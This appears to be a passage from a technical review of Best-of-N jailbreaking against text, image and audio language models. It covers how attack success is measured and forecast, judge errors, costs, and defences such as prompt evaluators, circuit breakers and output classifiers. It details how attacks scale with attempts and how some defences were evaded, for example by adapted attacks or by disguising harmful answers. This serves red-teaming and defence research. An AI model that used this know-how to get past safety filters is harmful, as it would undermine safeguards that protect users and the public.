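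Random search uses only the model's replies, so it works directly on closed models, but it may take thousands of queries for each request. A gradient attack requires the weights, or at least the encoder, and runs almost entirely on the attacker's own copy. The operator of a deployed model sees only the finished input, so rate limits and account monitoring have little to detect. If the deployed model is the same as the copy, a few queries may be enough.

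Optimised images also seem more reliable. Qi and colleagues' images produced harmful replies 50% to 91% of the time on requests they were not made for, whereas successful Best-of-N images worked again about 25% of the time on average. Part of this difference arises because Qi and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4, which was much easier to break than the commercial models in the Best-of-N experiments.

A single optimised image can work for many requests but usually on only one model, whereas Best-of-N has to be rerun for each request but the same procedure works on every model that accepts the input.

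The gradient may matter less than the choice of target. Geisler and colleagues tried token changes at random instead of using the gradient to choose them, and kept those that scored best on their harm-based objective. This beat the ordinary gradient attack, which uses a fixed target, by a large margin, and they suspect a link to the success of Best-of-N. Computing their score still requires the probabilities of whole replies, which an attacker who sees only the text doesn't have.

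None of these experiments maximises the full objective on images or sound. The image attacks optimise towards fixed texts or the encoder's output, and any that sample replies do so only to measure success. Geisler and Beyer optimise or exploit the distribution of replies, but only for text, on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Adding sampled replies to an image attack should be technically easier than it was for text. We would have learned little from doing so on the models from 2023, where attacks with fixed targets already succeeded almost every time, but we would learn more on recent models with stronger safety training.

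There is even less evidence on transformations. Image services routinely resize and compress uploads, and Geng and colleagues found that adding enough noise makes their images ineffective, so an attack that isn't designed to withstand such changes may fail outside the laboratory. Their audio results come from one 2023 model and use optimised sound files, which is much easier than using a recording that has to pass through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone.

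## How attack success is measured and forecast

An attack success rate can change when any part of the test changes. The earlier figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro show large effects from temperature and from N, the number of attempts allowed per request. Anyone who reports a rate should therefore state the requests, the exact version of the model, any filters around it, the perturbations, the judge, the temperature and N. They should also say whether the attacker drew a new perturbation for each attempt or sent the same input again.

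N matters even without perturbations. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 text prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to a small Qwen model. Increasing the number of replies per prompt from 5 to 150 barely changed the share of unsafe replies, an estimate of the average θ, which went from 7.50% to 7.54%. But it doubled the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply, from 771 to 1,554. Some of this increase may come from the judge, because a human disagreed with about a fifth of its "unsafe" verdicts in a check of 200 replies.

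### Judge errors over many attempts

Early automated judges often counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), such methods greatly overstate how well jailbreaks work compared with human judgments. One reason is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so it may comply without producing anything useful.

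Newer judges look at the content of the reply, but they still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of replies to text jailbreaks. The most accurate, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attempts as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other, which contained no outright refusals. JailbreakBench's judge, which asks a language model for a single verdict, did worse. In the set without refusals, more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures according to the human labels.

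The human labels are imperfect too, and each set came from the developers of one of the six judges. But JADES also came first on the set made by a competing judge's developers, so its lead probably does not depend on who built the test.

These error rates may be acceptable with one attempt per request, but Best-of-N gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. If the judge's errors are independent and it wrongly flags a reply with probability f per attempt, a request that never gets a harmful reply still counts as broken with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N, the same formula as for θ.

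| False-positive rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Mu's 3.9% does not apply to every attempt, because most replies in a Best-of-N run are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. If only 1% of attempts produce a harmless reply that isn't a refusal, and the judge makes no mistakes on the other 99%, then f is 0.039%. Even at that rate, about 32% of unbreakable requests would count as broken after 1,000 attempts and 94% after 7,200. The real figures could be lower if the judge's mistakes cluster on a few requests.

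When N is large, missed successes distort the results less than false positives do. A judge that overlooks a quarter of the harmful replies lowers each request's apparent θ by a quarter, so the attack needs a third more attempts to reach the same measured success rate. False positives raise every request's apparent θ to at least f, so nearly every request is counted as broken once N is well above 1/f. The curve then rises faster than a power law, just as it would if the model had a minimum chance of answering each request.

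Hughes and colleagues dealt with false positives in two stages. They first wrote filters based on patterns in the judge's mistakes. These filters excluded replies that had 50 words or fewer, differed from the request by no more than eight words, or contained phrases typical of a model trying to decode a garbled message. The length rule also removed most mistaken flags on replies in other languages, which were usually short.

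People then reviewed every reply the judge still flagged. Hughes and colleagues justify this step by citing *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and *Inference Scaling f-Laws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which is about repeated sampling with imperfect verifiers.

Human review introduces a smaller error in the opposite direction. The program stopped attacking with a request as soon as the judge flagged a reply. If a reviewer later rejected that reply, the request counted as a failed attack, although further attempts might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at large N. To avoid the problem, the program would have to resume the attack after each rejected reply.

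### Estimating the curve from one run

A single Best-of-N run records the attempt on which each request first succeeded, but another run would give different numbers. To estimate the average over many runs without performing them, Hughes and colleagues used bootstrapping, which simulates new data by resampling the data already collected. They shuffled each request's recorded failures and its final success, noted where the success fell, and repeated this for 100 simulated runs. If a request first succeeded on attempt 400, for example, its success falls within the first 100 attempts in about a quarter of the simulated runs.

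If no attempt at a request succeeded, reshuffling the attempts can't produce a success, so the request fails in every simulated run, as though its θ were zero. This is a poor assumption for forecasting, because a request with θ = 0.02% has an 82% chance of failing all of its first 1,000 attempts but an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000.

Reshuffling also overstates success for small numbers of attempts, because each recorded sequence ends with its first success. If that success came on attempt n, the estimated chance of success on a single attempt is 1/n. For a request with θ = 1%, this estimate averages 4.7%, because early successes produce very high values. The curve therefore starts too high and then rises too little, which would also tend to make forecasts too low.

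Hughes and colleagues calculated the error bars by reshuffling the attempts for the same 159 requests, so the bars do not show how much the success rate might change with other requests.

### Power-law forecasts from 1,000 attempts

To forecast the success rate at larger N, Hughes and colleagues took logarithms of their power law, −log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b). This gives log(−log ASR@N) = log a − b · log N, a straight line in log N. They fitted the line by linear regression to points spaced evenly on the logarithmic scale, so that the many points at large N would not dominate. The exponent b was similar for many models, while a varied more.

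They then used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The predictions missed by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech. The actual success rate on the six commercial models rose by about 15 points on average between 1,000 and 10,000 text attempts, so the text forecasts predicted most of the increase. However, they were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

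Hughes and colleagues blamed the zero probabilities and tried a modified bootstrap. For a request that broke on attempt n, they set θ to 1/n. For each unbroken request, they drew θ at random between the lowest θ among the broken requests and about 1/32 of that value. They tuned this range on one text run with GPT-4o mini.

This reduced the error for text attacks from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But its forecasts for image attacks were about twice the actual success rates. They were 32 points too high on Sonnet, where the actual rate was 33%, and 26 points too high on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where it was 25%.

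The tuning probably explains why. If the lowest θ among the broken requests is 1/1,000, the range implies that about two-thirds of the requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts will break by attempt 7,200. In the text runs, 59% of these requests broke by then on GPT-4o mini, but only 26% did on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A range that suits a weak model therefore overestimates the chance that hard requests will break on a strong one.

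### Forecasts from success counts

SABER, the method that Feng and colleagues built on the Beta model, estimates the share of very hard requests from the data instead of fixing it in advance. It has four steps:

1. Make n attempts at each request, without stopping at the first success, and count the successes k.
2. Find the values of α and β that make the observed counts most likely.
3. Calculate ASR@n, the share of requests with at least one success.
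4. Use α to extrapolate from ASR@n to a larger number of attempts N.

The second step uses the beta-binomial distribution, which combines the spread of θ across requests with the luck of n attempts. The probability of k successes is

Pr(k) = C(n, k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). A count of zero out of 100 then suggests a low θ but does not prove that θ is zero.

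For the last step, the Beta model implies that the unbroken share shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). Starting from the measured share at n gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator. It needs α but not β, and in most of their tests it did better than both the full Beta formula and a fitted power law. Starting from a measured success rate also corrects for some of the difference between the real distribution of θ and a Beta distribution.

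Take the attack by ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write jailbreaks, on GPT-4.1 mini. After 200 attempts, 66.88% of requests had broken, and the fitted α is 0.16. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.3312 × (200/1,000)^0.16 = 1 − 0.3312 × 0.773 = 74.4%

The factor 0.773 means that about 77% of the requests still unbroken after 200 attempts should remain unbroken after 800 more. The measured success rate after 1,000 attempts was 75.16%. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, because the 66.88% figure comes from a much larger sample than 200 attempts per request.

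In the actual tests, Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 replies per request for three text attacks on two models, using the same 159 HarmBench requests as Hughes and colleagues. They drew 100 replies per request, used them to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts, and compared the forecast with the rate in the full data. Their baseline set each request's θ to its observed share of successes, so it forecast that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. The table shows results for two of the attacks.

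| Attack and model | Judge | Measured | Baseline | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter changes, GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random letter changes, GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Random letter changes, Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Random letter changes, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
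| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

Over all 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, SABER had a mean error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a weak baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66.)

The forecasts were too low in 9 of the 12 combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but do not explain it. A rising exponent like the one Biroli measured would make the forecasts too low, because SABER assumes that α stays constant as N grows. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations, but with only 159 requests such a test can easily miss a real difference.

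The precision of the estimate of α depends on the number of requests as well as the number of attempts. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. But ten attempts are too few to measure θ well for any request where it is far below 10%, so a forecast from such data relies heavily on the assumption that θ follows a Beta distribution across requests.

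### Rankings and judges

The earlier example of random letter changes overtaking a trained attack model by the 15th attempt comes from tests of ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini. In the fitted distributions, the average success rate per attempt is about 27% for ADV-LLM and about 15% for random letter changes, but after 1,000 attempts the success rate was 75.2% for ADV-LLM and 92.6% for letter changes. More attempts helped ADV-LLM less because its θ was high on some requests and close to zero on others.

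The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of attack. In the table, two judges scored the same replies from Llama 3.1 8B to prompts with random letter changes, but their success rates differ by almost 10 points. The success rate reached 95% after 484 attempts when scored by the HarmBench classifier, a language model trained to recognise harmful replies, but only 88% after 1,000 when scored by the judge based on GPT-4.1 mini. With the GPT-4.1 mini judge's fitted α of 0.54, the anchored formula gives about 5,000 attempts for a 95% success rate, ten times as many as with the HarmBench classifier.

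Feng and colleagues did not report a human review of the flagged replies, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. Their "ground truth" is the judge's verdict on a larger sample. The small errors show that SABER can predict a judge's verdicts after more attempts, including false positives, but not how many requests really received a harmful answer.

### Forecasting the number of attempts

The anchored formula can also estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a target success rate τ:

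N ≈ n · [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Feng and colleagues tested this for a target success rate of 95%, using 200 attempts per request. They predicted that 466 attempts would be needed in one case (484 measured), 382 in another (320 measured) and 197 in a third (223 measured). These are good results, but the predictions did not extend far beyond the data.

When α is small, a slight error in it can greatly change the forecast number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. In the ADV-LLM example, reaching 95% takes about 27 million attempts if α is 0.16, 2.5 million if it is 0.20, and 1.4 billion if it is 0.12. Over the same range of α, the forecast success rate after 1,000 attempts varies only between 72.7% and 76.0%. Forecasts of the success rate at a moderately larger N are therefore much more reliable than forecasts of the attempts needed to succeed on the last few requests.

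All these tests used text. SABER needs only success counts, so researchers could apply it unchanged to images and recordings, but these results don't show whether its forecasts would be as accurate. Feng and colleagues list multimodal attacks as future work. For images and speech, the 2024 power-law forecasts remain the more direct evidence, but they cover only models from that year.

### Forecasting which inputs will fail

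The methods so far predict the share of requests on which an attack will succeed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead consider the chance that one fixed input produces a harmful reply, which is p_t in the earlier notation. They predict how high this chance will be for the worst of many inputs that a developer hasn't tested.

Let Q(n) be the value of p_t that one input in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n. Suppose p_t exceeds 10^(−8) for one input in 10 and 10^(−4) for one in 1,000. The exponent then halves with each hundredfold increase in n, so the forecast for one input in 100,000 is 10^(−2), or 1%. For real forecasts, Jones and colleagues fit the power law to the ten inputs with the highest p_t in a small test.

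Researchers had a language model write 100,000 text queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would produce a particular harmful reply. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts, which were fitted to only the ten most dangerous queries in each sample, were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method fitted to the whole sample.

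Most of these tests calculated the probability of a fixed reply directly, which takes little compute but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it does not cover an attacker who adapts to the model. Jones and colleagues also did not test perturbed images or recordings. An attacker who perturbs images draws the perturbations from a fixed distribution, which seems to suit the method, but measuring p_t for each image would require many replies to that image.

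Broadwater and Broadwater address the simpler question of which prompts to test further. Of the prompts they sent to the Qwen model, 4,923 had no unsafe reply in the first five. They trained a statistical model on those first results and the wording of the prompts, then used it to rank the 4,923 by risk. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed in the longer test, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Choosing the prompts most similar in meaning to known failures worked almost as well. This fits the evidence that much of the variation in θ comes from the request, though the study mostly tested small differences in ordinary prompts, not a jailbreak.

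### The cost of attempts

The cost of a Best-of-N run depends on the prices of the model and the judge. At 2024 prices, Hughes and colleagues estimated that a text run on GPT-4o would cost about $9 for N = 100 and $866 for N = 10,000. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the estimates were $34 and $3,428. These prices are out of date, but returns diminish whatever the price. On GPT-4o, the last 9,000 of the 10,000 attempts made up nine-tenths of the cost but raised the success rate by only about 14 percentage points.

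A forecast from 100 attempts can save a tester much of that expense, although SABER reduces the saving because it continues making attempts after the first success. The judge can also cost more than the model. On GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the GPT-4o judge accounted for 95% of the total estimated cost, which excluded human review.

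## Experiments with defences

A defence against Best-of-N jailbreaking can lower θ, the chance that one attempt succeeds, or limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Most published defences are meant to lower θ by changing the input, the model or the output. They require extra computation and make the system refuse some harmless requests.

### What a lower θ achieves

Lowering θ only delays an attacker who can keep trying. The number of attempts needed is roughly proportional to 1/θ. If a defence cuts θ tenfold, from 0.004 to 0.0004, an 87% chance of success takes 5,000 attempts instead of 500. At the 2024 prices that Hughes and colleagues used, 500 text attempts at each of 159 requests to GPT-4o cost about $43, so 5,000 attempts at each would cost about $430.

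If a defence cuts every request's θ tenfold, the curve of success rates keeps its shape, but reaching any given rate takes ten times as many attempts. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.4, the share of requests still unbroken after a given large number of attempts N rises by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Cutting θ a thousandfold helps much more, but an attacker can still offset this with enough attempts.

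Setting the temperature to 0 is not a reliable defence either, because the attacker can still try new inputs until one works. In the earlier tests, this setting barely reduced the text attack's successes on Claude 3 Opus, but more than halved them on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An input that works at temperature 0 also tends to keep working, so the attacker can reuse it.

### Defences that change the input

One defence is to transcribe the speech, or the text in an image, and give the model only the words. If every altered version of a request produces the same transcript, the alterations have no effect and the attacker is only resending the same request. This could help a good deal, since perturbed speech succeeded three to five times as often as plain resends in the earlier tests.

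Real transcripts contain errors that change with the recording, so some variation would remain. Transcription would also preserve changes made by translating the request into another language. Users would lose a lot, since the model would no longer receive tone of voice, music or anything in a picture except its text. An operator could avoid this loss by using the transcript only for a safety check, but a recording that the model understands and the transcriber does not would then get through. It is unclear whether anyone has tested either version against Best-of-N.

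For text, the survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes similar preprocessing that rewrites a prompt with synonyms or splits it into different tokens.

**Added noise.** Several audio defences add random noise to each recording. This can disrupt a perturbation that an attacker computed from gradients, because such perturbations depend on exact sample values. It should do little against Best-of-N, where the recording is already random and more noise only produces another random version. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) also point out in *SPIRIT* that noise makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

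**Smoothing.** A defender can instead make several perturbed copies of each input, collect a reply to each, and answer as the majority does. SmoothLLM is a well-known text version. If each copy gets a harmful reply with probability q, three or more of five copies do so with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

This is 5.8% when q = 20% and about 0.003% when q = 1.5%. The difference matters because successful Best-of-N recordings are fragile. Speeding them up by 10% cut their reliability on Gemini 1.5 Flash from about 15% to about 1.5%.

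The real benefit would be smaller than these figures, because an average of 1.5% can include a few recordings that nearly always work, and a majority vote does not stop those. When q is above 50%, voting makes a harmful answer more likely. Using five copies also requires the model to generate five replies to every request, including harmless ones.

**Detection by disagreement.** *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes an input in up to eight ways, gets the model's reply to each version, and measures how much the replies differ. Small changes often break a jailbreak but should barely alter the answer to a harmless question, so the system treats the input as an attack if the difference exceeds a threshold.

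They tested the detector on 11,000 text and image inputs, covering 15 kinds of attack that had worked on GPT-3.5 or MiniGPT-4. Some of these were jailbreaks and others tried to redirect the model to a different task. The detector classified 86.1% of text inputs and 82.9% of image inputs correctly. Using four copies instead of eight made little difference.

Accuracy on harmless inputs was just over 80%, so the system would block almost one in five of them. If it also caught 80% of Best-of-N attempts, an attacker would need about five times as many. That is a small benefit for a defence that generates up to eight extra replies per input. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may miss unfamiliar attacks and advise operators to tune it for each model.

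Best-of-N might be one of the attacks missed by a detector that looks for differences between the replies to altered copies of an input. If each of eight altered copies of a successful recording has a 1.5% chance of getting a harmful reply, there is at least an 89% chance that all eight replies are harmless. Most of the replies are then similar refusals, while the original recording still has about a 15% chance of success. A detector for Best-of-N would therefore have to treat repeated refusals as a warning too.

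**Prompt evaluation.** Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, designed a defence specifically for Best-of-N, though only for text. A separate language model, the evaluator, checks whether each prompt is dangerous or looks like an attempt to trick the model. Because the evaluator's verdicts vary, the system runs the check five times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 25 times with Llama 3 8B. Each "yes" adds two points and each "no" subtracts one. The system blocks any prompt with a positive total, so two "yes" verdicts out of five, or nine out of 25, are enough.

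The table shows the share of prompts that each evaluator blocked.

| Prompts | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks from the 2024 experiments | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| New jailbreaks that worked on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| New attempts that failed on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random perturbed requests | 1,590 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
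| Unperturbed harmful requests | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Ordinary prompts | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

When used as an evaluator, Llama 3 8B recognised as harmful nearly all of the prompts that had jailbroken it as a chatbot. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the strong results to the attacker's need for a prompt clear enough for the model to answer usefully, which also makes the prompt easy for the evaluator to recognise as harmful.

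They estimate that the defence makes Best-of-N "500 times or so harder", which corresponds to an evaluator that misses one successful prompt in 500. This is reasonable as an average, but even with no misses among 1,045 jailbreaks, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.35%, which would make the attack about 285 times harder.

However, most of the misses came from a few requests, mainly political persuasion, sexual fiction and a very short demand for racist abuse. The random set contained ten versions of each request, and both evaluators missed the same version of the demand for racist abuse. For that request, the defence may have made the attack only about ten times harder, although ten versions are too few for a precise estimate.

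The false-alarm figures are encouraging but are based on only 250 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.5% for Claude and 2.2% for Llama. All the attack prompts came from runs without the defence, and an attacker facing the defended system could look for perturbations that confuse the evaluator more than the model. Armstrong and colleagues left images and audio for later work.

**Audio guards and defensive prompts.** Feng, Liang and colleagues tested two defences against Best-of-N on the ten open audio models described earlier, with up to 20 recordings per request. VoiceShield, a classifier built on the Whisper speech recogniser, screens each recording before the model receives it. The other is a system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model to be careful.

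| Defence | Best-of-N, altered speaker | Best-of-N, altered recording | Fictional story | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 44.1% | 18.9% | 16.2% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 9.8% | 2.2% | 9.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield hardly affected the attack that altered the speaker, although it cut the success rate of openly worded spoken jailbreaks from 17.6% to 0.4%. A filter that stops most recordings can still fail against Best-of-N, because only one of the attacker's 20 recordings needs to get past both the filter and the model. The altered recordings also included other languages, which the classifier may handle less well.

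The defensive prompt worked much better against both versions of Best-of-N, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Those requests come from JailbreakBench and cover the same topics as its harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

The prompt's protection might also weaken with more attempts. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, θ, success rates of 45.8% and 9.8% after 20 attempts would imply a θ of about 3% without the prompt and 0.5% with it. The attacker would then need about 120 attempts to reach 45.8% with the prompt in place. If θ varies between requests and the prompt lowers each one by the same factor, the attacker would need more.

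*JALMBench* (2025) adapts several defensive prompts from work on images by replacing words such as "image" with "audio". ALMGuard, by Jin and colleagues, changes the audio rather than the prompt. According to Feng, Liang and colleagues, it adds a computed perturbation to selected frequency bands of the spectrogram to activate the model's own safety behaviour, with little effect on the meaning of the speech. In effect, the defender uses the attacker's gradient method to make refusal more likely.

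### Defences that change the model

**Adversarial training** teaches a model to refuse perturbed versions of harmful requests as well as plain ones. In the gradient version, developers repeatedly compute a perturbation that pushes the model towards a harmful reply, then train the model to refuse that input. Feng, Liang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Alexos and colleagues did this for a speech model and made it safer than standard safety training did. They also describe SEA, which generates vectors that imitate harmful recordings, so developers don't need real ones. Both methods require expensive retraining.

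Hughes and colleagues suggest using their successful Best-of-N attacks as training data. No developer can train on every possible image or recording, but a model might learn to refuse requests with perturbations like those in its training data. At large N, the benefit would depend on how many requests end up with θ well below 1/N, rather than on the average θ. An attacker could switch to a kind of perturbation that the training did not include.

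A model that reasons through a request before answering has more opportunity to recognise harm than one whose refusal depends on its opening words. But the model also samples its reasoning, so the outcome can still vary between attempts. Hughes and colleagues report successful attacks on OpenAI's o1, which is evidence that reasoning alone is not a sufficient defence, but only limited evidence about models trained since 2024.

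**Circuit breakers** train a model to disrupt its own internal representations when they resemble those that accompany harmful output. The model may begin to comply, but its reply should then break down into useless text. Because the defence targets the harmful content, it should in principle work however the request is worded or perturbed.

Hughes and colleagues tested text attacks on a Llama 3 8B model defended with circuit breakers. Best-of-N succeeded on 52% of requests within 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% on the undefended Llama 3.1 8B. The defence clearly helped, although the comparison is inexact because the defended model is based on a slightly older version.

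The researchers also attacked Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with other, undisclosed defences. Standard Best-of-N succeeded on only 5% of requests within 6,000 attempts. After they adapted the attack, the rate rose to 67%. A figure caption gives 86%, but the text gives 67% in three places, so 67% is probably correct.

If the adaptation multiplied every request's θ by the same factor, that factor was at least about 20. An evaluation that used only the standard attack would have greatly overestimated Cygnet's security.

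Cygnet's circuit breakers often activated too late. About 90% of the replies that the judge flagged contained a message that the system had interrupted the model, but by then the model had already given harmful information. Cygnet also began to refuse more requests during the experiments, including harmless ones.

**Internal defences for audio.** Some defences modify a trained model's internal processing without retraining the whole model. Djanibekov and colleagues first attacked two open speech models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, with perturbations computed from gradients. On 246 harmful questions, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time against Qwen2-Audio and 92% against LLaMA-Omni. Adding random noise to the same questions never succeeded, but that test did not reproduce the thousands of attempts used in Best-of-N.

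To defend the models, the researchers compared each neuron's activity on clean and attacked recordings and selected the neurons that changed most, between 0.1% and 20% of them depending on the test. They then set the activity of those neurons to its value for clean speech, added a constant to it, or switched the neurons off. In practice a defender has no clean copy of an attacker's recording, so the researchers propose using noise-removal software to approximate one.

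They report that these changes improve robustness by up to 99%, with negligible loss of ordinary performance. The result may not carry over to Best-of-N, because the neurons most sensitive to optimised noise may not be the ones that matter when an attacker changes the speed or pitch. However, noise removal could take out some of the random background sound. The attacker in this study knows the model's weights but not the defence.

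*AEGIS* (2026) addresses a failure found in six audio-language models. During successful jailbreaks, their middle layers still carried a signal that the request was risky, but the later layers did not turn it into a refusal. AEGIS measures that signal and, when it is strong, activates small added components in the later layers that make refusal more likely. Harmless requests should rarely activate these components, which would limit the disruption to users. Both the signal and the intervention also worked on kinds of jailbreak excluded from training.

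For text, *SoK* (2026) compares several defences against eleven attacks. The most effective was a guard that reads the model's internal state and blocks a prompt before the model answers. It reduced the success rates of nine attacks to nearly zero. Most defences had little effect on the model's performance in mathematics and logic.

### Defences that check the output

An output classifier avoids one weakness of input filters because it checks the model's reply, which the attacker does not directly perturb. Even when the image or recording is heavily distorted, a harmful reply is usually ordinary text.

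Armstrong and colleagues tried a simple check on replies, using the same Llama evaluator they had used on prompts. It blocked only 760 of 1,000 replies that an automated judge had counted as successful jailbreaks. Some of the other 240 may have been harmless, since the judge was also a small Llama model. The reply check did catch all three jailbreaks that the two prompt evaluators had missed, so checking both prompts and replies may work well.

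*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic that uses two classifiers trained to detect forbidden content. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply while the model is still writing it. The developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content, and use language models to generate training examples from it. The original system refused 0.38% of real users' queries and required 23% more computation.

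In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. Such attacks can also leave the attacker with a less capable model. On a test of graduate-level science questions, two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%.

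The successor replaces the separate classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the request. To reduce computation, it first uses a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model has already computed. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word does not stop a reply. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

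Human attackers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows the number of strategies that worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Computation is measured relative to the old design.

| System | Attack queries | Strategies found | User queries refused | Computing cost |
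|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in cost is the clearest gain. The improvement in security is less certain, because at the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 successful strategies on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The tests also differed in the models protected, the questions and the rewards.

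Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%. But their rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement does not come from the new design.

No attacker found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. No one in the official programme found one against the previous version either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

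These rates can't be used as values of θ because they count broad strategies per query, whereas Best-of-N succeeds with one harmful answer to one request. In a test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the best probe let through about 1.4%. The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the reply at any point. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed, and the interrupted replies from Cygnet show how a late flag can fail.

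### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

How much a good result shows about a defence depends on what the attacker knew about it. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites text prompts, distinguishes attackers who do not know about the defence from those who know it exists but not its exact rule. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they test the defence only against attackers who do not know about it. Many other defence tests have the same limit. The table shows what each of the main tests covers.

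| Defence | Input tested | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | Text and images | 15 known attacks |
| Prompt evaluation | Text | Best-of-N prompts made without the defence |
| VoiceShield and defensive prompt | Audio | Best-of-N against the defended model, 20 attempts |
| SPIRIT | Audio | Perturbations computed from gradients |
| AEGIS | Audio | Three jailbreak benchmarks |
| Circuit breakers | Text | Best-of-N against the defended model, 10,000 attempts |
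| Cygnet | Text | Best-of-N, 6,000 attempts, before and after adaptation |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Text | People who adjusted their attacks |

Running Best-of-N against the defended system is a harder test than replaying old prompts, because the search can find inputs that get past both the defence and the model. An adaptive attack is harder still, but these tests used one only against Cygnet and Anthropic's classifiers, both times with text. No test used Best-of-N with images against a defended model.

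### Limiting the sequence of attempts

Best-of-N produces many similar harmful requests, most of which fail. An operator can use this pattern to detect the attack even if no single attempt is easy to stop.

A rate limit restricts how many requests a user can send in a given time. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ = 0.004 and the limit is 20 attempts a day, the attacker has about an 8% chance of success each day and needs 25 days to make 500 attempts. The limit slows the attack but does not lower its eventual chance of success.

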